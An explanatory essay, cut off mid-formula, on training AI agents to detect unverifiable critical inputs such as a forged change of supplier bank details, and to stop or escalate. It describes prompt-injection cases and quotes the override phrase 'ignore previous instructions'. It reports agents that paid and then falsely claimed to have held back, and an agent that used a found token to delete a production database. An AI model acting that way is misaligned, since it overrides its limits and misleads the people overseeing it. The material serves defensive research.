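# Training AI agents to notice when they cannot verify a critical input and to stop

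## Agents and the inputs they act on

An AI agent is a language model that uses software to work towards a goal. It reads messages, searches files, fills in forms and runs commands, choosing each step based on the result of the last one. Much of the information an agent acts on comes from other people, and the agent cannot always check whether it is true. Training agents to notice when they cannot check, and to stop when a mistake would be serious, is a new area of research. It draws on older work on classifiers that can decline to answer, on computer security and on fraud control in payments.

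Suppose an agent in the accounts department of a British company has instructions to pay a supplier's £40,000 invoice today. This morning an email arrived, apparently from the supplier, saying that its bank details had changed and giving a new account number. The email may well be genuine, since companies do change banks, but it may also come from a criminal trying to steal the payment.

British banks call this fraud the invoice and mandate scam. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, the criminal waits until someone is about to pay a real invoice and then redirects the money, often after intercepting emails or breaking into an email account. In 2025, business accounts lost £28.0 million in 1,217 such cases, roughly £23,000 each, and victims got £10.6 million back. A message from a supplier's hijacked account has the right address and may sit in the right thread, so an agent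 may not detect the fraud by reading the email more closely.

### From the email to the transfer

The agent opens the mailbox and gets back the text of the email. It looks up the supplier in the company's records and finds the name, the address and the old account number. Then it fills in the payee, amount and reference for the transfer. It now has two account numbers, the old one from the records and a newer one from the email, and it enters the newer one and sends the money.

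Each of these steps is a tool call. The model writes the name of a function and the values to pass to it, called arguments. The model cannot move money by itself. The software around it, called the harness, runs the call and returns the result, and the model then decides what to do next. The harness can also block a call before it runs. Definitions of the harness vary. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) includes the tools and the standing instructions in it, whereas Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* lists tools separately and adds the environment, meaning the product the agent runs in and the files and systems it can reach. In both accounts, the agent acts, looks at the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished or needs a person.

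Commercial products already do most of this job. The agent described in Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* monitors a mailbox for invoices, extracts the details from the PDF, matches them to a known vendor and drafts an entry for a human supervisor to review. It stops when it cannot identify the vendor. If the supervisor has it create a new vendor record, that record stays blocked until a person releases it. Microsoft notes that companies usually approve vendors and their bank accounts by phoning the vendor's finance department. It also advises customers to keep the mailbox internal, so that employees see incoming invoices first and can spot fraud. This agent's work ends with a purchase invoice in the accounting system, whereas the agent in the example can also send the money.

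### One stream of text

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and produces more tokens. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) calls the input sequence the context. It contains the company's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the invoice, the supplier record and the email. A sentence announcing new bank details has the same tokens whether the supplier's finance director or a thief typed it.

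Other software can keep commands separate from data. A database engine, properly used, will never run a customer's surname as a command. Language models have no such separation. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". The article is about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in material that the model will process. The forged email is in one respect harder to catch, because it need not contain any command that looks out of place, only a false statement of fact in ordinary business English. A filter that searches for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" would find nothing.

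Harnesses give the context some structure by labeling each stretch of text with a role, such as system, user or tool, and developers train models to give some roles more weight. But a label identifies the channel through which a sentence arrived, and a forged email arrives through the same channel as a true one. Models also do not reliably give each role its intended weight. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, kept the wording of conflicting instructions fixed and changed only how they reached the model: as the operator's policy, a configuration file, a user's message, a tool result or a saved note. They ran 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and scored almost 1.9 million replies. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one followed the first. When the same instructions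 arrived in separate messages, that share dropped by 20 to 61 percentage points.

The models also hardly ever mentioned the conflict. By a keyword count, at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting lines flagged the conflict or hedged. A keyword count will miss some hedges, and the conflicts concerned things like the format of a field name or where to save a file, where a sensible assistant might just pick one. The study also didn't include the leading closed models. Even so, the low rate is a concern, because an agent that has one account number from the records and another from an email should treat the disagreement as important information.

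It would help the agent here to know each input's provenance, meaning where it came from and who handled it. A colleague may have entered the old account number years ago after phoning the supplier, whereas the new one came from outside this morning. For tool-using agents, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) puts particular weight on the provenance of arguments, because a legitimate tool becomes unsafe once its argument values derive from an untrusted source. In the example, the transfer tool works as intended, and only the account number is wrong.

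*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) traces this to agents treating the user's request, documents and tool results alike when planning, so that any of them can fill any field. In the paper's example, a user wants tables extracted from two PDFs and a report filed in a named code repository. Hidden text in a PDF supplies the name of an attacker's repository, and the agent files the report there. The report can also go to the wrong place without an attacker, if the agent mistakes a table heading for the repository name. In the invoice case, a supplier's email is a reasonable source for things such as a query about a delivery date, but a poor one for the number that determines who receives £40,000. That number is the critical input because, if it is false, the payment is wrong, at a cost that matters. It is also unverifiable if the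 agent has no way to check it that a forger could not fake.

### Ways of not paying

An agent stops when it withholds the action that depends on the doubtful input and says why. It can do this in several ways, which leave the accounts department in different positions at the end of the workday.

The agent can abstain, reporting that it has not paid the invoice because it could not confirm the new bank details. Or it can ask a question, for instance whether the manager who assigned the task has heard from the supplier about a change of bank, and carry on once it has the answer. It matters whom the agent asks, because a reply to the email would go to the person who may have forged it.

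The agent can also escalate, which means handing the decision itself to someone better placed to make it, such as a payments controller who can phone the supplier on the number already on file. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that a proper handoff includes what the agent attempted, which condition it could not meet and what the human now has to decide. Under the paper's scheme, the agent may run one limited check before handing off. If the check settles the doubt, the agent proceeds. Otherwise, it passes the case on without trying again.

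In a silent halt, the agent does not pay the invoice but gives no reason, or it closes with a summary of the invoice that leaves out the missing payment. No money is misdirected, but the supplier is unpaid and nobody in the department knows there is a problem. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found silent halts in 17.8% of the runs in which their test agents should have stopped. They gave credit only for an explicit refusal or a request for clarification, both of which they call abstention. In a further 2.6% of those runs, the agent took the action and then claimed to have held back. In the accounts department, such an agent would have paid out the £40,000 and recorded the payment as on hold.

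AI agents already stop in everyday use, at least in programming. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic sampled 500,000 completed turns of its coding agent, Claude Code, and used its model Claude to classify the reasons for stopping. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Requests for missing passwords or access made up 12%, and requests for approval before an action made up 11%. Doubt about whether an input was genuine does not appear among the common reasons. This may be due more to the type of work than to the model, since programmers rarely receive forged documents such as fake invoices.

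### How the models learn to act

A language model first learns to predict the next token across a very large amount of text. Developers then train it on human feedback. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Agents usually also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. This works best where a program can check the result, for example by running a software test or comparing the final state of a database with the correct one. In the accounts department, the check might be that the ledger shows the invoice as paid. A careful payment and a lucky guess would both pass this check, which is one reason why training can favour going ahead. Developers can also reward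 stopping. Anthropic describes training scenarios that put Claude in ambiguous situations and reinforce its choice to pause rather than assume.

### Why a wrong action differs from a wrong answer

Suppose a clerk asks a chatbot for a supplier's account number and gets the wrong one. The clerk still has to type it in and may notice that it does not match last month's payment. An agent that makes the same mistake pays the wrong account before a clerk has that chance to catch it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that the two cases differ in kind as well as in severity, because agents take irreversible actions, their errors build up over many steps, and their decision to proceed is invisible.

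A bank transfer is among the hardest office tasks to reverse. Nobody can cancel a Faster Payment, the near-instant kind that British banks use, once it has been sent, according to Pay.UK's *How Faster Payments work*. The banks have an agreed procedure for trying to recover money sent by mistake, but it starts after the money has left the account.

Few of an agent's steps are like this. Liu and colleagues sort tools into those that look something up, those that verify, and those that commit, meaning they change something in the world. Opening the mailbox is a lookup, and sending the transfer is a commit. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public interface, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Claude classified these calls too, and it could not tell whether an action was real or part of a simulation. If the 0.8% figure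 is roughly right, a rule that made agents stop only before irreversible actions would seldom interrupt their work.

However, an agent has to stop before it commits to an action, and agents get this order wrong. In one task from Liu and colleagues, the user wanted a flight cancelled and rebooked, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before noticing the contradiction, which left the user without a seat.

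In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups in nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misreading of a routine task and records a 30-hour outage. Ticong (2026), in *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'*, reported the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane, that the agent had found an access token in an unrelated file and used it. The agent acted on an unchecked assumption rather than forged information, and the deletion happened too fast for a person to object.

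Errors also build on one another. After accepting the new account number, the accounts agent might update the supplier's record. The next month, it finds the criminal's number in the company's own files and pays the next invoice, this time without an email that might raise doubt. A check against the records would have caught the discrepancy on the first day, but now it would appear to confirm the false number.

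Agents keep logs, but these tend not to show that an agent decided to go ahead without verifying an input. Microsoft gives its Payables Agent its own user identity so that an auditor can attribute every action to it. A log of those actions would record a transfer of £40,000, the time and the receiving account. It would not necessarily record that the agent had two account numbers, had no means of choosing between them and chose anyway. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want agents to record each pause and the condition that caused it. An agent that never pauses writes no such entry, so a person who reads the log afterwards cannot tell a checked payment from a guess.

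Which inputs should an agent check before acting on them, and how can it recognise one it cannot check? When does stopping do less harm than acting, and can training teach an agent to stop in those cases but still pay legitimate invoices?

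## What makes an input critical and what makes it unverifiable

The accounts agent has read an invoice, a supplier record and an email. Almost anything in them could be false, but most of it makes no difference to the payment. The £40,000 still reaches the right company if the invoice misspells the supplier's street or the email gives the sender the wrong job title, but it goes to a thief if the new account number is false.

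### Critical inputs

An input is critical to an action when some value that the agent cannot rule out would make the action wrong, at a cost that matters. To apply this test, keep the planned action fixed and vary the truth. Let *a* be the planned action, *V* the set of values the truth could still have given what the agent has ruled out, and *L(a, v)* the loss from doing *a* when the truth is *v*. The input is critical if at least one *v* in *V* satisfies

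*L(a, v) − L(a\*, v) > c*

where *a\** is the best action if *v* is true, and *c* is the smallest loss the company cares about.

For the account number, *V* has at least two members, since the supplier may have moved to the new account or may still use the old one. If it still uses the old one, paying into the new one could lose £40,000, so the number is critical for any sensible *c*. The wording of the invoice is not critical, because the right payment is the same whether the goods appear as "seating" or "office chairs". A wrong payment reference might take somebody at the supplier ten minutes to match by hand, a small loss that most companies would put below *c*.

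Whether an input is critical depends on the action and on what the agent already knows. The account number is not critical if the agent is only filing the email. The amount would be critical if the agent did not already know that the department's own purchase order is for £40,000. An input can be critical even when it is very likely true, because the definition does not depend on probability. The agent has to weigh that likelihood against the consequences of stopping or continuing when it decides whether to stop.

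### What counts as an independent check

A check on a critical input is independent if a false input would change its result and whoever could fake the input could not also fake the check.

The first condition is an old idea in the theory of knowledge. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum discusses the philosopher Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, who relies on her car's fuel gauge without knowing whether it works. Each day she reads the gauge, concludes that the tank holds what the gauge shows, and notes that the two match. After many days she decides that the gauge is reliable, but she would have decided the same about a broken one. Titelbaum calls this a no-lose investigation. Roxanne starts without justification for her conclusion, knows in advance that nothing she finds will count against it, and is supposed to end up justified if it is true. He argues that no correct theory of justification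 can allow this, because an investigation that cannot undermine a conclusion cannot support it either. A dipstick would be a better test because it could show that the gauge is wrong.

If the accounts agent replies to the email to ask whether the new details are right, it is doing much the same as Roxanne. Both the real supplier and the thief would say yes. The value of a "yes" depends on how much more likely it is when the details are genuine than when they are forged. If the agent starts with odds of nine to one that the details are genuine, and both senders are certain to say yes, the odds after the reply are still nine to one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts that the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid made the same point about people when he called it ridiculous to find out whether a man is honest by asking him.

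Titelbaum notes that little has been written on what makes a check "independent" in such cases. With a fuel gauge, it may be enough that the dipstick and the gauge fail for different reasons. Payments need the second condition because they involve an adversary. If an honest clerk at the supplier mistyped the new account number, a reply asking for confirmation might well catch the error, because the clerk would look again. The same reply is worthless if a thief sent the email. A thief cannot fake a bank's confirmation that the new account exists, but that check doesn't detect the fraud either. The thief's account does exist, so the result is the same whether or not the email is genuine.

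### Checks that lead back to the same source

Calling the phone number in the email is no safer than replying to the email, because the thief chose the number. Calling a number that a colleague put on file years ago is much better, because breaking into the supplier's mailbox doesn't give the thief control of its phone line. But the agent needs to know that nobody has changed the number on file since.

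The supplier register is a good check only while it is independent of the email. If somebody has already updated it from the email, the two will agree whoever sent the message. He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, offer a formal test for this. They draw every stored item as a point in a graph, with arrows to it from the items it depends on, and follow the arrows back to the original sources, or roots. If *R(u)* and *R(v)* are the sets of accepted roots behind two items *u* and *v*, the items are independent when

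*R(u) ≠ ∅, R(v) ≠ ∅ and R(u) ∩ R(v) = ∅*

The test requires each item to have at least one accepted root and the items to have none in common. The updated register entry and the email share a root, so they fail. But a thief who sent a letter as well as an email would create two separate roots, and the two items would pass if the company's policy accepted both roots. The graph only records which document came from which, so the policy still has to take account of who could have produced each one.

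Web pages raise this problem on a larger scale, because sites copy from one another. Journalists have long had a two-source rule, and *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) points out that it counts independent sources, not publications. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether twelve language models make this distinction by giving them sets of five pages about invented facts. In one set, all five pages date the founding of a place called Veramoor to 1204, and all trace back to an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. Over 100 such cases, seven models presented the claim as established between 29% and 96% of the time. The other five did so at most 5% of the time but accepted 79% to 100% of matching claims backed by independent records, so their low rate was not just caution.

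Some of that success came from the wording of the original source, which revealed that the source was weak. When the researchers wrote all the pages in the same neutral style, so that only the citations showed who had copied whom, just three models (GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8) treated claims with one shared origin very differently from claims with two separate origins. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had looked nearly perfect, accepted most of the claims with a single origin. This result is more relevant to the accounts agent because a competent forger also writes neutrally.

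Models can also fail to use the facts they have about a shared origin. Jiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, the weakest performer, a map of which page cited which, and it still presented 22 of 30 claims as established. When they instead gave it the conclusion about the claim's provenance, it presented none as established. In another test, GPT-4o judged 97 of 100 weak claims correctly when asked directly, but when the next step received only its written summary, 76 of the 100 answers called the claim established. Attaching the model's own label to the summary reduced that to 3.

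Adding more agents does not provide a second source either. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), several agents read one shared feed. Their acceptance of a rumour stayed above 50% both under majority voting and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions. If a second agent in the accounts department reads the same email and agrees that the supplier has changed banks, its agreement adds very little evidence that the change is real.

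An agent may also be tempted to rely on its own notes, because they look like things it already knows. He and Yu describe an agent that reads an untrusted document claiming that the user prefers to disclose data publicly. The agent condenses the claim into a line in the user's profile, and in a later session it finds the line and tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly." Storing the claim made it easier to retrieve but added no evidence for it. Under He and Yu's rules, something derived from an unverified document can never later count as an observed event. A note can still be useful if it records a real check. For example, the accounts agent may have a note that a colleague rang the number on file on 3 March and the supplier's finance department confirmed the change. That note is evidence of a check as long as the thief could not have caused it to be written.

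Finally, a message may claim to come from the company that developed the model, or from the operator that runs the agent, and say that the new details are approved. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes how its models should rank instructions from OpenAI, developers and users when these conflict. The first version of that specification, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, told models to assume that attachments and tool outputs contain untrusted data, and to treat any instructions in them as information. A line claiming to be from the developer therefore has no more authority than the rest of the email it appears in. However, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source changes how much weight models give to evidence, even when nothing in the conversation authenticates that source.

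Proving who sent the message would not prove that the new bank details are correct. An operator has the authority to instruct the agent but may know nothing about the supplier's bank. If the finance director did write "the new details are fine", the agent still needs to know whether the director phoned the supplier or only read the same email.

### Unverifiable, unverified and merely odd

An input is unverifiable when the agent cannot check it independently with the tools, permissions and time it has. Whether an input is verifiable therefore depends on the agent's situation as much as on the input. The payments controller can verify the supplier's new account number by phoning the supplier on the number on file, but an agent with only a mailbox, a register and a transfer tool cannot. The company could make the account number verifiable for the agent by giving it a way to request a call and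 wait for the result.

Several other problems look similar but need different remedies.

| The input is | In the invoice case | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | The agent could read the log of calls to suppliers but has not | Reading it |
| Missing | Neither the invoice nor the register gives an account number | Asking for one, then checking it |
| Ambiguous | Two suppliers on file have the same name | Asking the manager which one to pay |
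| Contradictory | The register and the email give different numbers | Evidence about which number is right |
| Stale | The register holds a number from before the supplier changed banks | A newer record from an independent source |
| Surprising | A supplier moves its account abroad after twenty years | A check, if the input is critical |
| Unverifiable | The agent has no way to reach the supplier except through the email | Handing the case to someone who does |

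An input can have more than one of these problems. The new account number, for example, is unverifiable and also contradicts the register. The contradiction alerts the agent to a problem but does not show which number is wrong, since the one in the register may be out of date.

Surprise is a poor guide to whether an input can be verified, because a forged email about bank details may look routine and an odd request may be easy to confirm. The difference between unverified and unverifiable inputs also matters when interpreting test results. In the benchmark from *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* (Sheng, Wang and Zhou, 2026), every case gave the agent some way to find out the truth, so the failures there involve inputs that agents could have checked but did not.

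### Three gaps

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian group the reasons for an agent to pause into three kinds of gap. A specification gap exists when the agent lacks something the tool requires for a valid call. Their example is a request to give Sarah a $500 bonus in a company with two Sarahs, where the payment tool also requires a reason. A verification gap exists when the agent needs to confirm the state of things before it acts, or whether its last action worked, and cannot. An authority gap exists when the next step would create a binding commitment or make a high-impact change that the user has not explicitly approved. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want company policy to define what counts as high-impact, because a model can misjudge this or be persuaded to change its judgment.

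The accounts agent mainly faces a verification gap. It has every field that the transfer tool needs, and the manager has told it to pay the invoice.

The boundaries are less clear than the definitions suggest. Having two account numbers for one payment resembles having two Sarahs for one bonus, which is a specification gap. But the agent can resolve the bonus case by asking the person who requested it, who knows which Sarah they meant, whereas the manager's intentions don't determine which account the supplier owns.

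The authority gap overlaps too. The manager approved a payment to the supplier, but arguably not to whoever owns the new account. The agent could show the manager the new number and ask for explicit approval. If the manager has only read the same email and says yes, that closes the authority gap, but the account is still unverified and the thief would get the money with the manager's approval.

In Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's experiments, an agent may run only one limited check before handing off. It polls the system up to five times, half a second apart, to see whether an action took effect. After a bonus payment, for instance, it looks for a new entry in the ledger. This is a sensible way to catch a delay or a failed write, but it would not catch the fraud, because the ledger gains an entry no matter who owns the receiving account, and by then the money has gone. Also, only 24 of their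 120 hazardous scenarios were verification gaps, and all 24 were in human resources and server administration. Their results for the checkpoint they built on the three gaps are therefore weak evidence about forged inputs.

### Does every check need another check?

There is an obvious objection to telling agents not to act on critical inputs they cannot verify. The number on file is a good check on the email, but the agent has not checked the number on file. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

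1. An agent must not act on a critical input that it has not verified.
2. To verify one input, the agent has to rely on another.
3. If this other input were false, the action could be wrong at the same cost, so it is critical too.
4. The agent has a finite number of inputs, so the chain of checks must either return to an input it has already used or end at one it has not verified.
5. Going round in a circle verifies nothing, and ending at an unverified input breaks the rule in step 1.

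The agent is therefore never allowed to take an action that matters. It isn't even allowed to stop, because leaving the invoice unpaid also relies on inputs, such as the belief that the supplier can wait until tomorrow.

The ancient sceptics argued that we need reliable sources to know which beliefs are true, and need true beliefs to know which sources are reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes C. A. J. Coady's version of this problem, which is about learning from other people. If I ask Bill whether Alice tells the truth, and ask Carly whether Bill does, I must eventually either go back to Alice or keep looking for new people to ask. Coady was arguing against the view that we may believe what people tell us only if we have reasons to think testimony is generally reliable, and those reasons don't themselves depend on testimony.

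One reply is that only critical inputs need checking. This excludes most of the agent's inputs, but not the number on file, which becomes critical as soon as the agent relies on it. Still, step 3 is weaker than it looks. If a colleague mistyped the supplier's phone number years ago, the agent's call reaches a stranger, the check fails and no money moves. The wrong number would cause a wrong payment only if it reached someone ready to confirm the thief's account. Each further step in the chain can therefore leave fewer ways for the payment to go wrong. But some remain, since a thief may have gotten into the register months ago, and the reply includes no criterion for when the agent may rule out such a possibility.

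A second reply is that the standard can rise with the stakes. A company might accept an emailed change of details for a £40 refund, require a phone call for £40,000, and want two people to make separate calls for £4 million. Careful people behave roughly this way, and it explains how a chain of checks can be long enough without being endless. It doesn't settle where to set the thresholds, which depends on how much harm errors and delays do. The stakes are also an input that someone can manipulate. A thief who knows that the phone calls start at £10,000 can send five invoices for £8,000 each.

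The third reply is that the chain ends where somebody has decided to trust a source. Computer security depends on such decisions. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *trust anchor* as an authoritative entity "for which trust is assumed". A web browser, for example, accepts a site's certificate because a chain of signatures leads back to an authority that the browser's makers chose to trust. Wittgenstein similarly thought that some propositions have to stay fixed, like the hinges of a door, if we are to investigate anything else. The philosopher Crispin Wright developed this into the claim that we are entitled to take certain sources as reliable without first having evidence that they are.

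The usual objection to Wright's view, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is that it shows only that trusting these sources is practical and gives no reason to think they are reliable. This matters less for a company than for a theory of knowledge, because a company needs a workable rule and someone to answer for it. But declaring the supplier register trustworthy still does nothing to keep false entries out of it. People also have to decide which sources the agent should trust, and that decision has to reach the agent through a channel outsiders cannot write to. If the agent could choose its own trusted sources based on what it reads, a thief could nominate one by email.

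The debate about testimony offers two starting points for deciding how much an agent should require of sources that nobody has vouched for. Local reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons, not themselves based on testimony, to think that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. Non-reductionists hold that we have a presumptive right to believe what people tell us unless we have reason to doubt it. Their critics reply that this would permit us to believe an anonymous blogger just because we have no reason to distrust them.

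A mixed rule seems more workable for the accounts agent than either position as it stands. The agent can accept non-critical inputs unless something counts against them, but for a critical one it needs an independent check that ends at a source the company has chosen to trust. The reductionist demand, taken strictly, would stop almost all the agent's work. A person can test a friend's claim to have a new puppy by going to see it, but nearly everything the agent learns about the supplier is something that somebody wrote down. The presumptive right would let the agent accept a bank account number too easily, unless it counts the clash with the register as a reason for doubt. Fricker made a similar compromise for people, in which adults need positive reasons to believe what they are told but small children do not. Her rule depends on who is listening, while the agent's has to depend on how much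 harm a false statement would do.

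## When stopping is better than acting

A rule requiring independent checks of critical inputs doesn't specify how sure the agent must be before it can skip one. Any email about bank details and the invoice attached to it could be forged, but a department that phoned every supplier about every document would pay suppliers late. The right amount of checking depends on the cost of a wrong payment, the cost of a check and how often the check works. Statisticians studied this trade-off long before language models existed, for programs that classify items and can decline to classify the hard ones.

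### Declining some cases

Selective prediction means letting a model decline the cases on which it is likely to be wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define a selective classifier as a pair of functions *(f, g)*. For a case *x*, *f(x)* is the prediction, and *g(x)* is 1 if the system gives that prediction and 0 if it declines. Two numbers then describe how well it does:

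*coverage = E[g(X)]*

*risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / coverage*

Here *E* is the average over all cases, *Y* is the correct answer, and *ℓ* is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Coverage is therefore the share of cases the system accepts, and risk is its error rate on those cases.

Suppose an agent ranks 1,000 invoices by how sure it is that the payment details are right. If it pays them all and gets 20 wrong, its coverage is 100% and its risk is 2%. If it pays only the 800 it is surest about and gets four wrong, coverage falls to 80% and risk to 0.5%. Plotting risk against coverage for every possible cut-off gives the risk-coverage curve. The curve is flat if the ranking is useless, because the agent leaves good and bad invoices unpaid in equal proportion and risk stays at 2%.

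El-Yaniv and Wiener studied whether a learner can bring its risk of error down to zero by declining some cases, when a perfect rule exists and the learner has to find it from examples. If the rule is one of a finite list, the learner can answer only where every rule that fits the examples agrees. It then never errs, and it declines fewer cases as the examples accumulate. With an infinite list there is no such guarantee. Even for simple linear classifiers, they construct a case in which a learner that must never err has to decline everything. An accounts agent that must never pay a thief may be in a similar position, because it can be sure of complying only if it pays nobody.

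### Chow's rule

To choose a point on the curve, we need to say how bad an error is. Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer −λ and an abstention 0. If *p* is the chance of being right, the average score for answering is

*p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ*

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better exactly when

*p > λ / (1 + λ)*

This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970, and the right-hand side is Chow's threshold. If the penalty for an error equals the reward for a right answer, the threshold is 50%. It rises to 90% for λ = 9 and to 99.9% for λ = 999. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) state the rule in this form in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, but they also show that training a model on the same scores can push it towards refusing everything.

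If *p* is the true probability, Chow's rule also gives the best possible risk-coverage curve, because any other way of choosing 800 invoices out of 1,000 would replace a safer invoice with a riskier one.

Sometimes nobody can put a number on λ. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot deciding when to disengage, for which it is hard to say what either an error or an abstention costs. Their alternative is to fix a target error rate and cover as many cases as possible without exceeding it. Their algorithm sorts a set of labelled examples by the classifier's confidence and searches for the threshold with the highest coverage at which it can still guarantee the target. On ImageNet, a standard photo-labelling test, it guaranteed an error rate of at most 2% with probability 99.9% while answering almost 60% of the cases.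 (The classifier got five guesses per photo.)

### When someone else decides

In Chow's setting, abstaining carries a fixed penalty, regardless of what happens to the case afterwards. But an accounts agent that declines to make a payment usually hands the case to a person, who may also get it wrong. Research on learning to defer takes into account how likely that person is to be wrong.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that if all errors cost the same and asking is free, the system should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about that case. Let *q* be the expert's chance of being right, and let *c* be the cost of asking, as a fraction of the cost of an error. Predicting has an expected cost of *1 − p*, and deferring has one of *(1 − q) + c*. The system should therefore defer when

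*p < q − c*

With a perfect expert, this is Chow's rule again, with a threshold of *1 − c*.

The expert may have information that the model lacks. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's examples, the expert is reliable on one group of cases, partly because of such information, and the best model defers on that group and specialises in the rest. If developers train the model first and only then decide when it should defer, some of the training is wasted on cases that the expert would have handled better. In the accounts department, the controller can get extra information by phoning the number on file. Making the agent slightly better at judging the style of supplier emails would add little to that. It would be more useful to make the agent better at deciding which cases need a call.

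The information the expert receives also matters. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses both who decides and what information that person gets, with a penalty for each. A controller who gets only the forged email may be no better able to judge it than the agent.

### The price of a phone call

For payments, it is easier to work with the chance of forgery than with the chance of being right. Call it *F*. Let *L* be the loss from a forged payment and *c* the cost of a check, and assume for now that the check always catches a forgery. Paying without checking then loses *F × L* on average, while checking costs *c* whatever the answer. So the agent should escalate when

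*F > c / L*

If a phone call by the payments controller costs £25 in staff time and the invoice is for £40,000, the call is worth making when the chance that the payment is going to a thief is above 25/40,000, or 1 in 1,600. For a £40 invoice, the chance would have to be above 25/40, or 62.5%.

This is Chow's rule with the costs in pounds. Paying a genuine invoice unchecked saves £25 compared with making the call, and paying a forged one loses £39,975 more than making the call. So λ is 39,975/25 = 1,599, and Chow's threshold is 1,599/1,600. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the same formula, 1 − c/L, for language-model agents that can either carry out a decision or pass it to a person. They prove that this is the only threshold that minimises the expected cost if the agent's probabilities are accurate.

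If the controller catches only half the forgeries, a check still costs £25 but prevents only half the expected loss. It is then worth making when *F × L / 2 > c*, which raises the threshold to 1 in 800. If the controller catches a share *k* of forgeries, the threshold is *c / (kL)*. The agent should therefore escalate less when the controller is worse, because each check prevents less loss. With a 1% chance of forgery, a perfect check reduces the expected cost from £400 to £25, while a half-effective one reduces it only to £225. The company would gain far more from improving the check than from fine-tuning the agent's threshold.

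*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) gives a slightly different formula for a small model that can hand its work to a larger one. At the last step, the small model should escalate if its chance of being right is below *q − c/L*, where *q* is the larger model's chance of being right on any case. This formula suits a larger model that redoes a programming task and may introduce its own mistakes. It suits the controller less well, because a failed phone check lets an existing forgery through but doesn't turn a genuine account into a thief's.

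### Why a fixed duty to check may do better

The agent needs to be more than 99.9% sure that the new bank details are genuine to skip the call on a £40,000 payment, and an email that looks fine doesn't justify that much confidence. The agent has to distinguish a 1-in-1,000 chance of forgery, which calls for a check, from a 1-in-3,000 chance, which doesn't.

Testing whether it can do this would take a long time. The bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv use implies that, even if the agent never makes a mistake, it would need about 4,800 payments with known outcomes before the company could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,600 were forged. For 99.9% confidence, it would need about 11,000. A company that sees 200 changes of bank details a year would need 24 years to reach 4,800. The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones, but criminals have an incentive to change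 their methods.

The company could instead require a call for every change of bank details, however genuine the email looks. Calls for all 200 changes would cost £5,000 a year. If each change affects a £40,000 payment, the calls pay for themselves by preventing one theft every eight years. A confidence estimate that let the agent skip 90% of the calls would save £4,500 a year, but one extra missed forgery would cancel almost nine years of those savings.

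This argument works only because the duty is narrow. If the company had to call about every invoice, say 20,000 a year, it would spend £500,000, mostly to check accounts it had already paid many times without trouble. A good trigger covers only the small class of inputs where forgeries concentrate, here new or changed account numbers. The agent can recognise these by checking the register, without estimating how honest the sender is.

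A confidence estimate makes more sense for small payments. With a threshold of 62.5%, the agent only needs to know whether an email is somewhat more likely to be forged than genuine, and an error of a few percentage points in its estimate rarely changes the decision.

### Checking as a third option

The *c/L* rule compares paying straight away with checking first, but the agent can also hold the payment without checking. Suppose that holding a genuine invoice costs £200 in late fees and annoyance, and holding a forged one costs nothing. With a 1% chance of forgery, paying now costs £400 on average and holding costs £198. Checking first costs only £25 if the check is perfect, because the agent then pays a genuine invoice and holds a forged one.

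Decision theorists call the gain from such a check the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, adapt it to language-model agents that can ask their users questions, and trace the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer's work of 1961 and Howard's of 1966. Let *b* be the agent's current beliefs and *V(b)* the expected result of the best action given those beliefs. Then the value of a question is

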